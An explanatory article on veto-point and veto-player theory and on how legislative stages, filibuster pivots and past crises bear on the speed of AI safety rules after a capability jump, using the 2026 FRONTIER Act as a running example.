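# How veto points affect the speed of AI safety rules after a sudden jump in capability

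## What are veto points, and how is the speed of a response measured?

A veto point is a stage in the making of a law or regulation at which someone can stop it. A committee can decline to vote on a bill, a chamber can vote it down, a president can refuse to sign it, and a court can strike it down once it is law. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why some countries change their policies readily while others facing similar problems do not. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers occasionally find that a new model can do something dangerous that officials had expected years later or not at all, and those officials may then want new safety rules within days or weeks. Whether they get them depends largely on how many veto points a proposal must pass before it becomes binding, and on who can block it at each one.

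The term "veto points" comes from research into why some Western European governments had passed health reforms that doctors opposed, when many scholars believed the medical profession could block them. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, compared the lobbying of medical associations in Switzerland, France and Sweden. She concluded that doctors' power to block reforms came from the opportunities the political system gave them, not from the profession itself. Immergut (2010), in *Political Institutions*, later added that veto points don't block laws by themselves. Opponents have to use them, so a law without opponents can pass through many veto points quickly.

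Veto players are the individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis (1995) defined them this way in *Decision Making in Political Systems* and built a theory of policy change on the concept. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players, as are the parties of a governing coalition in a parliamentary system. Veto players, which are people or bodies, do not always correspond to veto points, which are stages. The Senate, for example, is one veto player, and on Tsebelis's definition it agrees by majority, but 41 senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate. The vote to end debate is therefore a veto point within a single veto player. Identifying the veto players is difficult, and Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, named it as one of three problems that empirical studies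 of veto players face.

The status quo is the set of rules that stay in force if nobody agrees on a change, so people who are content with it don't need to do anything to keep it. In July 2026, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to require AI developers to submit to independent audits. Under the status quo, federal law did not require these audits, and that continued for as long as there was no vote.

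A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is larger or earlier than governments had planned for. A warning event is a publicly known event that shows a new danger before the worst harm occurs. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of a leap in hacking ability. The leap was a capability jump, and the announcement was a warning event.

### Where a federal bill can stop

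The FRONTIER Act is a good bill to follow through Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require transparency, outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone piece of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the Speaker refers each House bill to every committee with jurisdiction over any part of it, so a narrower bill has an easier start because it tends to go to fewer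 committees.

**Committee.** A committee receives far more bills than it can work on, and its chair picks which ones get a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. A bill can therefore stop here without anyone voting against it. In August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia pushed for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan proposal for AI guardrails and said the vote might not come until next year (Mark 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*).

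Putting off a bill until next year delays it by more than a few months, because a bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The present Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill still in committee at that point lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

**House floor.** Committee approval only puts a bill on a calendar, and many bills there never get a vote. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved another Obernolte bill, which would write the government's AI standards office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The majority party's leaders decide which bills come up. They can use suspension of the rules,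 which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the other nine to four, for a tailored rule that lets a simple majority pass the bill. If the leaders want a bill, the House can pass it in a day or two.

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but Senate rules give a bare majority no way to end debate. Supporters must file a cloture motion (a motion to end debate) with 16 signatures, wait two days of session, and then win the votes of three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60, or the bill stalls. If they succeed, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. Opponents can force supporters through this process twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and once on the bill itself, so even 60 determined senators may need a week or more.

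Democrats will control the new Senate from January 2027, but Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, puts them four votes short of 60. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, found the party divided over changing the rule. Mesa also describes a smaller, bipartisan package from Senators Jeff Merkley and Steve Daines, which itself needs 67 votes. It would let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority, keep the 60-vote threshold for other bills, and cut the 30 hours to 12. For a bipartisan AI safety bill, the simple-majority rule would probably matter far more than the 18 hours saved.

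**Agreement between the chambers.** Both chambers must pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. Otherwise the two trade amendments, or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise that each chamber must pass unchanged. In the Senate that can mean another round of cloture.

**President.** The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If the president does neither, it becomes law unsigned, except in some cases when Congress has adjourned. Veto overrides need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeed. President Trump holds the veto until January 2029.

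**Courts** can block a law after it is signed. Anyone the law injures may sue, and a judge can suspend it during the case or strike it down at the end. A 2024 law required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell it or face a ban. The owner sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban took effect.

The waiting periods that the rules impose on a bill with solid support add up to perhaps three weeks. When a bill takes months or years, most of that time is spent waiting for a chair or party leader to schedule it, or for enough members to agree.

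### Two ways to shorten the path

The Senate's quickest route is unanimous consent. If no senator objects, the Senate can take up a bill immediately and vote on agreed terms without cloture. A single objection blocks this, so each of the hundred senators is in effect a veto player. Senators often warn their leader in advance that they would object, which is called a "hold". Unanimous consent suits narrow, uncontroversial measures, and it would work for an AI safety rule only in the rare case that no senator was willing to be seen blocking it.

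The other route is to attach a measure to a bill that Congress cannot easily let fail, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The act can include non-military provisions. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) lists survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers among the provisions of the 2026 version. The Senate's looser rules on what subjects amendments may cover make this route easier. Opponents of the measure must then vote against the whole defence bill or persuade its managers to drop the measure. Congress passed the TikTok law in a similar way, as part of a foreign aid package, after the House had passed it separately and the Senate had not acted on it.

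The drawback is that Congress passes the defence bill only about once a year. By October 2026 the House had passed the bill for 2027, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved it, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). After a warning event that autumn, Congress might still have had time to add AI safety rules to the bill. After one in January, the rules would have to wait most of a year for the next bill. That October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), urged Congress to use the bill to limit military AI, though these limits would apply to the Defense Department and not to AI developers in general.

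### What makes an event count politically

These stages matter only once members of Congress want a rule, and often an event makes them want one. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws officials' attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines a potential focusing event more exactly. The event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm to an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same moment. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

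Some AI warning events fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event well. An incident with a date and a named victim is the closest match to an oil spill. A new model's high score on a hacking test fits poorly because it looks more like what Kingdon called an indicator, a measure that officials watch as it gradually rises. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) argued in *During Disaster* that even COVID-19 was not a focusing event by Birkland's definition because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts and had no single location, although it profoundly affected what Congress discussed. They also noted that indicators that accumulate fast enough, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does. Rapid AI progress may have the same effect.

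School shootings reach the top of the political agenda but seldom change policy, because each side of a bitterly contested issue floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but the president signed the Act in August 1990, about 17 months after the tanker ran aground in March 1989. DeLeo and colleagues describe the window for change as fairly short, lasting while the public and the media are still watching. Opponents who cannot win a vote in the first month may therefore only need to use veto points to delay it until people have stopped paying attention. Windows also tend to open after repeated experience of the same problem rather than a single event, so the first AI warning event of its kind may well lead to less policy change than the third.

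### Counting the days

Response time is the number of days from the warning event to one of three later steps:

- (a) the first official act, such as an emergency meeting, a formal demand for information or an order to an agency;
- (b) the adoption of the first binding duty, meaning a rule that a developer can be penalised for breaking;
- (c) the day on which that duty comes into force.

A voluntary deal between a government and AI companies can count as a first official act. Even a detailed deal does not count as a binding duty, because a company can abandon it without penalty.

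A government can respond quickly by one measure and slowly by another. Suppose a warning event occurs on 1 March. In one country, the prime minister convenes an emergency meeting the next day, and parliament passes a law on 15 January that gives companies a year to comply. In another, officials are silent until 20 March, when a regulator uses a power it already holds to order safety tests from 1 April. The first country takes 1 day to act, 320 days to adopt a duty and 685 days to bring it into force. The second takes 19, 19 and 31 days. News coverage in March would have made the first country look faster, but its developers would have had no new obligation for almost two years.

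Lawmakers often leave a gap between adopting a rule and bringing it into force so that companies have time to comply. The TikTok ban took effect 270 days after the president signed the law. Enforcement can be delayed further. The day after the ban began, a new president ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days.

The start date needs as much care as the end date. A company may know of a capability jump from its own tests weeks before anyone outside does. A government cannot respond to a jump it has not heard of, so this delay counts as part of the company's disclosure time, not the government's response time. Disclosure delays have other remedies, such as the incident reports that the FRONTIER Act would require. Sometimes officials learn of a jump in a private briefing before the public does. Counting from the public announcement then makes the government look faster than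 it was, so the date of the briefing, where it is known, is a fairer start.

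## Why would more veto players slow a response, and when would they not?

A new rule passes only if every veto player prefers it to the one in force, so each extra player is one more person or body that may prefer the existing rule. This is the basic reason governments with many veto players tend to respond slowly. But the number of players is a poor guide on its own. Some add no obstacle, and a rule can pass even with a dozen players if an event changes the right players' minds. Tsebelis worked out which players matter in his 1995 article, and developed the argument in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) and the book *Veto Players* (2002).

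### The rules that everyone can accept

Suppose government rules for AI developers range in strictness from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest anyone has in mind). A player's ideal point is the strictness they would choose if deciding alone. Tsebelis assumes that players judge every other rule by its distance from their ideal point, so a rule ten points too strict is as bad as one ten points too lax.

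Suppose the current rule is at 25, and three players have to agree on any change: a sceptic with an ideal point of 20, a moderate at 45 and an advocate of strict rules at 60. The moderate is 20 points away from the current rule and prefers anything between 25 and 65 to it. The advocate is 35 points away and prefers anything between 25 and 95. The sceptic already finds the rule slightly too strict and would accept only something between 15 and 25. These ranges overlap only at 25, because the sceptic blocks anything stricter and the other two block anything laxer.

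Tsebelis calls the set of rules that could replace the status quo its "winset". Adding a player can never enlarge the winset, because a new player can only reject rules that the others would have accepted. Moving players apart can also shrink it. If the status quo is at 25, two players at 60 and 75 would both accept anything from 25 to 95. If the first player were at 40 instead, they would both accept only 25 to 55. Two players who disagree widely can therefore block a change that five like-minded players would pass.

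If the winset is small, a big change is impossible and a small one may not be worth the effort of passing. Tsebelis therefore uses the winset's size to measure how open a political system is to change. He takes no side on whether openness is good, since people who like the current rules will want a system that is hard to change.

Until 1987, the member governments of the European Community normally decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act then reduced the number of veto players on many questions by letting a qualified majority decide them. Tsebelis credits this change with the hundreds of laws that completed the single market within five years.

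Most real bargains involve more than one issue. With two issues, the rules a player would accept fill a circle around that player's ideal point, and the winset is the area where the players' circles overlap. A second issue can make possible a deal that the first alone doesn't allow, as when a sceptic accepts stricter federal rules because they preempt state ones.

### Players who add nothing

If a fourth player joins with an ideal point of 50, the winset does not change. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a new player whose ideal point lies between those of the existing players adds no constraint.

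A player prefers a new rule to the old one if the player's ideal point is closer to the new rule. For a proposal to move from 25 to 41, that means an ideal point above 33, the halfway mark. If the most reluctant and the keenest players are both above 33, so is everyone between them. Players in the middle therefore agree to any change that the two at the ends both accept. The same reasoning works for several issues at once, with a dividing line or plane in place of the halfway mark.

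France is an example of the rule. The French president has to sign the government's ordinances, a kind of decree. When the president comes from the same majority as parliament, this requirement makes no difference. In the 1980s François Mitterrand, a Socialist president, refused to sign a right-wing majority's ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

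By this reasoning, a party that controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency would be a single veto player if its members always voted together. Members of American parties don't always do so, so Tsebelis counts three veto players, whose positions move closer together or further apart with elections.

Absorbed veto players can still slow a response. A committee whose members have the same preferences as the rest of the chamber won't block a bill that the chamber wants, but the bill still has to wait for the committee to mark it up.

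### What a warning event changes

Suppose an event raises all three ideal points by 15, to 35, 60 and 75. The sceptic now finds the rule at 25 too lax by 10 points and would see any rule between 25 and 45 as an improvement. The moderate and the advocate would accept much stricter rules. A law can now pass, but it will be weak. Even if the advocate writes it, it can't go beyond 45, the moderate's ideal point before the event.

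Suppose instead that the event moves the sceptic by only 3 points, to 23, and the others by 15 as before. The sceptic still finds the current rule a little too strict, so no change passes.

| Effect of the event | Sceptic | Moderate | Advocate | Stricter rules that all three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the event) | 20 | 45 | 60 | None |
| Everyone moves by 15 | 35 | 60 | 75 | Up to 45 |
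| Sceptic moves by 3, the others by 15 | 23 | 60 | 75 | None |
| Only the sceptic moves, by 15 | 35 | 45 | 60 | Up to 45 |

The limit depends more on how far the most reluctant player moves than on how many players there are. In the last row, the event moves only the sceptic, and the limit is the same as when it moves everybody. Greater alarm among the moderate and the advocate matters only if it helps to persuade the sceptic. Removing the moderate or the advocate from the bargain would leave every entry in the last column unchanged, while removing the sceptic in the second row would raise the limit from 45 to 95.

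The sceptic has to move by more than 5 points before any stricter rule becomes possible. After that, each further point raises the strictest rule the sceptic would accept by two points. A sceptic at 26 would accept a rule of up to 27, but few politicians would bother to pass a law for so small a change. These limits assume that the sceptic minds excessive and inadequate rules equally. A sceptic who minds excessive rules more would not accept a rule as strict as 45.

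Within the range that everyone accepts, the player who writes the proposal has the advantage. The law will be at 35 if the sceptic at 35 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and at 45 if the advocate makes it. Tsebelis points out that in presidential systems Congress writes the bill and the president can only accept or reject it, while in parliamentary systems the government usually writes it. President Clinton's health plan took two years to draft, and congressional committees then proposed so many contradictory changes that its supporters gave up. A proposer who is content with the status quo can also propose nothing, as a committee chair does by never scheduling a bill for markup.

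### The sixtieth senator

Treating a chamber as one player near its middle works reasonably well when a simple majority decides, but badly for the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel built a theory of American lawmaking around "pivots", the individual members whose votes decide whether a bill gets through.

Senators can be ranked from 1 to 100 by how strict they want AI rules to be, with the laxest first. A stricter rule needs 60 votes, and the easiest to win are those of the 60 strictest senators. The hardest of these to persuade is the 41st senator, called the filibuster pivot. If that senator prefers the current rule, the bill fails even with 59 votes in favour. A laxer rule needs the votes of the first 60 senators, so its pivot is the 60th. No proposal can replace a rule that lies between these two senators' ideal points, a range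 called the gridlock interval.

The president can widen the range of existing policies that Congress cannot change. In Krehbiel's model, as an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes it, the middle legislator proposes a bill or accepts the status quo, the filibuster pivot decides whether to allow a vote, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can then override a veto. An override takes 67 senators if all vote. If the president opposes stricter rules, the Senate's override pivot is therefore the 34th senator, counting from the most reluctant, who is more reluctant than the 41st. *Revolving Gridlock*, David Brady and Craig Volden's book about Congress from Carter to Clinton, builds on Krehbiel's theory. It adds that when the president is less extreme than the override pivot, the president's own view sets the limit, because satisfying the president is easier than overriding a veto.

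Krehbiel concludes that gridlock is normal even when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. A party with 53 senators still needs seven from the other side to end a filibuster. Democrats will be four votes short of 60 in the Senate that meets in January 2027. If that Senate split exactly by party over an AI safety rule that Democrats favoured, supporters would need the fourth most willing Republican, the filibuster pivot, to end a filibuster and the eleventh to override a veto. Senators will not divide so neatly in practice, since the FRONTIER Act has backers in both parties.

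The further apart the pivots are, the more they obstruct. If the 34th and 60th senators want nearly the same thing, the interval between them is narrow and Congress can correct most rules that fall out of line. In a polarised Senate the interval is wide. In the worked example, it ran from the sceptic's ideal point at 20 to the advocate's at 60 before the event. When everyone moved by 15, the interval became 35 to 75, so the rule at 25 fell outside it and could be changed. When the sceptic moved only to 23, the rule was still inside the interval and could not be changed.

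### Rules that weaken while nobody changes them

A rule can also fall out of the gridlock interval while everyone's views stay the same. Brady and Volden's example is the federal minimum wage, which stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 through the end of the decade while inflation cut its purchasing power by about a quarter. By 1989 even fairly conservative members wanted an increase. Brady and Volden place the override pivot's ideal wage at $4.00, which is 65 cents above the old wage, so the pivot would accept anything up to $4.65. Congress passed an increase to $4.55. President George H. W. Bush, who had offered $4.25, vetoed the bill, and more than 34 senators had promised to uphold the veto, so the Democratic leaders settled for $4.25. Brady and Volden chose the pivot's position themselves, so the episode illustrates their model more than it tests it.

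AI safety rules can lose value in the same way. A law that requires developers to test for the dangers of last year's models protects people less when a new model brings different dangers, even if its text stays the same. Suppose a capability jump cuts the current rule's protection from 25 to 10, while the sceptic's ideal point stays at 20. The rule is now too weak even for the sceptic, who will accept any replacement up to 30. Tsebelis allows for this when he remarks that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", because a shock can make the result of doing nothing worse.

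A jump in capability will only persuade a sceptic who cares about protection. A sceptic who objects to what rules cost companies will see no reason to change position, because the jump hasn't made the existing rule any cheaper.

### Officials who can act alone

Gridlock in the legislature can give courts and agencies more freedom. Tsebelis argues that they can interpret the law as they like within the range where the veto players disagree, because the legislature can't agree to overrule them. With the original ideal points of 20, 45 and 60, suppose an agency already has the legal power to tighten the rule from 25 to 55. The sceptic would like to undo the change and the moderate would like to soften it, but the advocate would veto any law that did either. The disagreement that stops Congress from acting quickly can therefore protect an agency's quick response. It can also protect an agency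 that relaxes a rule, and a court can still decide that the agency never had the power to act.

### Why possible changes still take months

Tsebelis's theory addresses whether a change is possible, but not how soon it would happen. His 2000 article deliberately leaves out how impatient the players are, although his earlier work with Jeannette Money showed that this can matter a lot. They found cases in which the British House of Lords, which is not a veto player for most bills because it can only delay them, killed a bill by holding it up until an election.

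The best-known explanation of such delays comes from economics. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) asked why governments run deficits that everybody knows they can't sustain, when waiting makes the eventual fix more expensive. They argued that the two sides agree a fix is needed but not on who should pay for it, and each can block the other's plan. Whoever gives in first bears more than half the cost, and neither side knows how much the delay is hurting the other, so both hold out. Economists call this a war of attrition.

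Each side holds out as long as its expected gain from waiting a little longer exceeds its loss from the delay. Suppose one side loses 2 units for each week of delay, sees a one-in-ten chance each week that its opponent will give in, and would be 30 units better off winning than giving in. Its expected gain from another week is a tenth of 30, or 3, which exceeds the loss of 2, so it waits. If a crisis raises the weekly loss to 4, it gives in. In the full model, each side works out its opponent's chance of conceding from what it knows about the range of possible losses from delay.

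France in the 1920s fits this well. In the autumn of 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, socialists wanted a levy on capital, and both refused. About eighteen months of inaction followed, with rising inflation and capital leaving the country. A tax bill passed in March 1924, but it did not settle the problem for long. In 1926 Raymond Poincaré finally stabilised the budget with a programme much like the one he had in 1924, which his opponents had not been ready to accept at the time.

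*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) argues that a crisis shortens the wait by making delay more painful, especially when it hurts one side more than the other. An election can also shorten the wait by settling which side is stronger, so both sides tend to hold out just before the vote and the loser may concede just after. The paper's data on deficits and inflation fit both predictions. Anything that makes delay less painful lengthens the wait. When governments link wages to prices, for example, inflation hurts less and the argument can go on for longer.

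Disputes over AI safety rules could easily take this form. After a warning event, members of Congress might all agree that someone must test new models, then spend a year arguing over whether the largest developers, all developers or taxpayers should pay. A voluntary agreement with the companies might prolong the argument, as linking wages to prices does, because it makes the lack of a law easier to bear. In September 2026, Brett Guthrie said that a House committee vote might wait until the next year. His remark fits the model's prediction of delay before an election, though a crowded calendar explains it just as well.

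The model fits less well here because it assumes that everyone wants some change, whereas a sceptic with an ideal point of 23 is content with the current rule and isn't holding out for better terms. It also assumes that the people who block an agreement suffer from the delay. The victims of a dangerous AI system may have no veto, and their losses will speed up a law only if voters blame the politicians who can block it.

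### Ganghof's objections

Ganghof's 2003 review points out that it can be hard to decide who counts as a veto player when applying Tsebelis's theory. Tsebelis expects that courts usually won't add a veto player, because politicians appoint judges who share their views. Ganghof replies that judges may share the politicians' goals and still disagree about the law. In Germany, the parties and constitutional judges all believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties gave up some of that equality to protect revenue and win votes. The judges had to decide what the constitution allowed, and the court became a decisive veto player on tax. A judge who is worried about AI could likewise strike down a safety rule because the agency that wrote it lacked the authority. A practical solution, which Tsebelis's theory permits, is to count a court as a veto player wherever a serious legal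 challenge is likely.

Politicians may also refuse a deal that improves on the current rule, because passing it would help their rivals at the next election. Ganghof measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the furthest distance from the ideal point that a player will tolerate in a new rule, divided by the distance of the current rule. Tsebelis in effect assumes that the ratio is 1. With the earlier ideal points of 35, 60 and 75, suppose the advocate has a ratio of one half. The current rule is 50 points from the advocate's ideal, so the advocate rejects anything more than 25 points away, or below 50. The sceptic accepts nothing above 45. No law passes, although all three would prefer a rule of 40 to the current one. With a Democratic Senate and a Republican president from January 2027, either party might have a motive to hold out like this. The ratio can also be above 1, for instance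 after a frightening event, when a politician would accept a slightly worse rule to have done something.

The other problem is measuring what players want. Researchers often rely on scores that place parties on a general left-right scale, which give little information about their positions on a particular policy and even less about their positions on AI. Ganghof also warns of circular reasoning. If an analyst infers a senator's position from a vote and then explains the vote by the position, the theory can never be wrong. He suggests that it may be better to treat it as a framework for organising explanations than as a testable theory.

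Shocks make the effect of veto players even harder to measure. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and one statistical study found smaller cuts where there was more than one veto player. Ganghof objects that the shock had changed finance ministers' beliefs about the effects of high tax rates, even in left-wing governments. If so, the shock probably also brought the veto players within each country closer to agreement, and their number would no longer matter. Australia's Labor government, for example, made large cuts even though the Senate could have vetoed them.

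The theory can accommodate part of this objection by treating a change of belief as a move of a player's ideal point, as in the worked example. *Vetospieler und Institutionen* (Ganghof and Schulze, 2015) distinguishes the pure theory from its application and its testing. For any set of positions, an analyst can use the theory to work out which laws each player would accept, but not how far an event will move a particular senator. That has to be estimated from other evidence, such as public statements, earlier votes and proposed amendments, collected before the vote being explained. These estimates will be rough because there have been few floor votes on AI safety, and small errors matter. If an analyst knows only that the sceptic's ideal point after an event is between 23 and 35, the forecast ranges from no law to a law at 45.

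## What does research on past crises show about veto players?

Financial crises are a good test of veto player theory because a currency can collapse in a day and leave a government only weeks to respond. A comparison of four Southeast Asian countries in 1997 supports the claim that many veto players slow a government down. It also shows a drawback of having only one veto player, which is that the government can reverse its policies as quickly as it adopts them.

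### Four governments in the 1997 crisis

MacIntyre's *Institutions and Investors* (2001) compares Thailand, the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia, which had fairly similar economies and were all hit by the crisis within weeks. It was hard to predict from their starting positions which would suffer most. In September 1996 the magazine *Euromoney* gave the Philippines the lowest credit rating of the four, yet over the next two years investment and growth fell least there, much more in Malaysia and Thailand, and most in Indonesia, whose economy shrank by 13 per cent in 1998.

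MacIntyre traced the difference to veto power. Thai governments were coalitions of six or more parties, and any party could threaten to bring down the cabinet by walking out, so he counted at least six veto players. The Philippines had three (the president, the House and the Senate), plus a Supreme Court that occasionally blocked measures. Malaysia and Indonesia each had one, the leadership of the dominant party in Malaysia and President Suharto in Indonesia. MacIntyre counted the Thai parties separately even though they hardly differed in ideology, which might seem to reduce them to one or two veto players under Tsebelis's absorption rule. He did so because they were competing for public money, and each gained by objecting to a proposal until the others bought its support.

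On 3 March 1997 Thailand's finance minister and central bank governor announced on television that the ten weakest finance companies had 60 days to raise new capital. Senior members of the government who had interests in some of these companies blocked the plan, and the central bank lent the companies large sums to keep them open. On 27 June a new finance minister suspended 16 companies and gave them 30 days to arrange mergers, but the second-largest party in the coalition blocked that too. The currency collapsed on 2 July, and by late July emergency loans to the 16 companies had reached about a tenth of national income. In August the government suspended another 42 companies, and in October it extended their deadline without setting a new date. Although the government had first acted early, finance companies were still escaping its requirements when the prime minister announced his resignation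 on 3 November, eight months after the broadcast.

Indonesia moved much faster. In August 1997 it froze all government spending for two weeks and raised interest rates sharply. By the end of October it had signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and almost immediately it began closing 16 banks. Nobody could stop Suharto from taking these steps or from reversing them. He soon signed a decree reviving 15 big projects that the government had postponed or put under review. One of his sons, whose bank had just closed, told reporters that he had taken over another bank. From November the central bank, which had severely restricted the banks' access to cash in August, lent to them heavily.

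Malaysia changed its economic policy repeatedly. In August 1997 Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad restricted currency trading and promised to continue expensive building projects. In December his finance minister cut the budget by 18 per cent and postponed the projects that had not started. By the middle of 1998 Mahathir was pushing for more spending again, and at the end of August he suspended the currency's convertibility and then sacked the minister.

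The Philippines was slower than either but steadier. President Fidel Ramos cut departments' non-staff spending by 25 per cent on his own authority, and the central bank tightened bank rules under powers Congress had already given it. Measures that needed Congress took longer. An income tax reform the country had promised the IMF passed on 8 December, five months after the peso fell. The Supreme Court struck down a law deregulating the oil industry on 5 November, and Congress did not agree on a replacement until early 1998. Even so, the Philippines was the only one of the four whose credit rating held steady.

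MacIntyre describes a U-shaped curve in which the risk that policy poses to investors is high with one veto player, falls with a few, and rises again with many. The curve measures risk, not speed. Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster than the Philippines, which acted faster than Thailand, as Tsebelis would predict. Risk follows a U shape because investors also care whether a decision will last. AI developers have the same concern, since a company that expects a safety rule to disappear within three months has little reason to hire people to comply with it.

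Four cases can't prove much, as MacIntyre acknowledges. The Philippines also had less short-term foreign debt than Thailand, partly because it had returned to international capital markets only in 1993. MacIntyre expects the curve to fit developing countries best. Most rich democracies sit near the middle, and those that concentrate power, such as Britain, have independent courts and central banks that keep policy from swinging as it did in Indonesia.

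### Does the pattern hold in more countries?

In *Political Institutions and Economic Performance*, Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti tested the U-shaped pattern on 44 developing countries affected by the wave of devaluations that followed Thailand's. They compared each country's average growth in 1997–2002 with its growth in 1990–97 to see whether political institutions changed how much damage a devaluation did.

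The answer depended on how they measured veto power. One measure was political scientist Witold Henisz's index of constraints on the executive, where higher scores mean more constraint. Their estimates with this index imply that a devaluation of average size reduced growth by about 2.7 percentage points a year in a country scoring 0, by almost nothing in a country scoring 0.3, and by about 2.7 points again in a country scoring 0.6, which matches MacIntyre's U. The other measure, a count of checks on the executive from a World Bank database, gave the opposite pattern, with the worst results in the middle, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out there being no curve.

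A simpler comparison, based on whether the chief executive's party controlled the legislature, gave a clearer result. An average devaluation reduced growth by about 2.2 percentage points a year when the party lacked control, but this loss disappeared when it had control. Unified government therefore seems to help, as the theory suggests, though growth over five years is only an indirect sign of how quickly a government acted. The sample also leaves out Thailand, the clearest case of paralysis.

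Hicken and colleagues emphasise that countries recovered better when their leaders needed the support of a larger part of the population to stay in office. They argue that leaders who are accountable in this way find ways round institutional obstacles because they will lose office if they fail. The effect survived most of their tests but weakened when they added the count of checks on the executive, which partly measures the same thing.

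Voters put more of this pressure on some governments than on others. Chwieroth and Walter (2015) argue in *Great expectations, veto players, and the changing politics of banking crises* that voters in many democracies came to expect governments to prevent and soften banking crises only after the 1930s. They found that voters' readiness to punish the governing parties after a crisis also depended on how far veto players constrained policy. AI may still be at the earlier stage, where voters don't yet expect governments to prevent or soften a crisis and so have little reason to punish them for failing to.

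### When more veto players mean less delay

Some research on banking crises points the other way. Keefer (2001), in *Banking crises and the effect of political checks and balances*, found that when banks failed, governments with more veto players gave the financial sector less public money and were more likely to deal promptly with insolvent banks instead of leaving them open.

Keefer's explanation is that veto players have to share whatever a lobby offers them. Suppose a favour to bank owners is worth 60 in total to the politicians who grant it, and each of them would lose 20 by angering voters. Two veto players would get 30 each and accept. Six would get 10 each and refuse. The effect weakens when the favour is worth a lot, because even a small share may be enough. If the favour were worth 150, each of the six would get 25 and accept.

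This logic assumes that a favour needs every veto player's agreement. Keefer points out that if the lobby benefits from inaction and the veto players don't collude, the lobby has to win over only one of them, so the number of players makes almost no difference. Something close to this happened in Thailand, where the finance companies had protectors inside the coalition. The same is mostly true of AI rules, because a developer that opposes audits needs only one committee chair, or 41 senators, to keep the status quo. Extra veto players would help protect the public only if the developer wanted something new, such as a subsidy or an exemption from an existing law.

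### Governments that bargain repeatedly

Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi (2008), in *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability*, question whether a government has to choose between stability and flexibility. They consider a veto player who blocks a change that would benefit the country. Other politicians could compensate that player, but often only by promising a future policy, and no court will enforce such a promise. The promise is credible only if the politicians expect to keep dealing with each other and breaking it would leave them worse off than keeping it.

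Suppose a shock each year leads to a proposed reform that takes 3 points from one of three parties, with each equally likely to lose, and gives 3 to each of the others. If every reform passes, a party gains 3 points in two years out of three and loses 3 in the other, for an average gain of 1 point a year. A party that vetoes this year's reform avoids losing 3 points, but the others then stop cooperating and it gives up its average gain of 1 point in every later year. It therefore does better to accept the loss if it expects to keep bargaining for more than three further years, and to veto if it expects to be out of politics by next year.

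Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) argue in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* that more veto players can make cooperation easier. In their model, only some of three political players hold a veto at any one time. A player in power may fear that an opponent will replace it, and can protect its policy by locking it in, for example through the constitution or a treaty with heavy exit penalties. Nobody can then adjust the policy when circumstances change. If one veto seat is filled at random, each player has a one-in-three chance of holding it next time. With two seats the chance is two in three, so each player has less reason to lock in its policy now.

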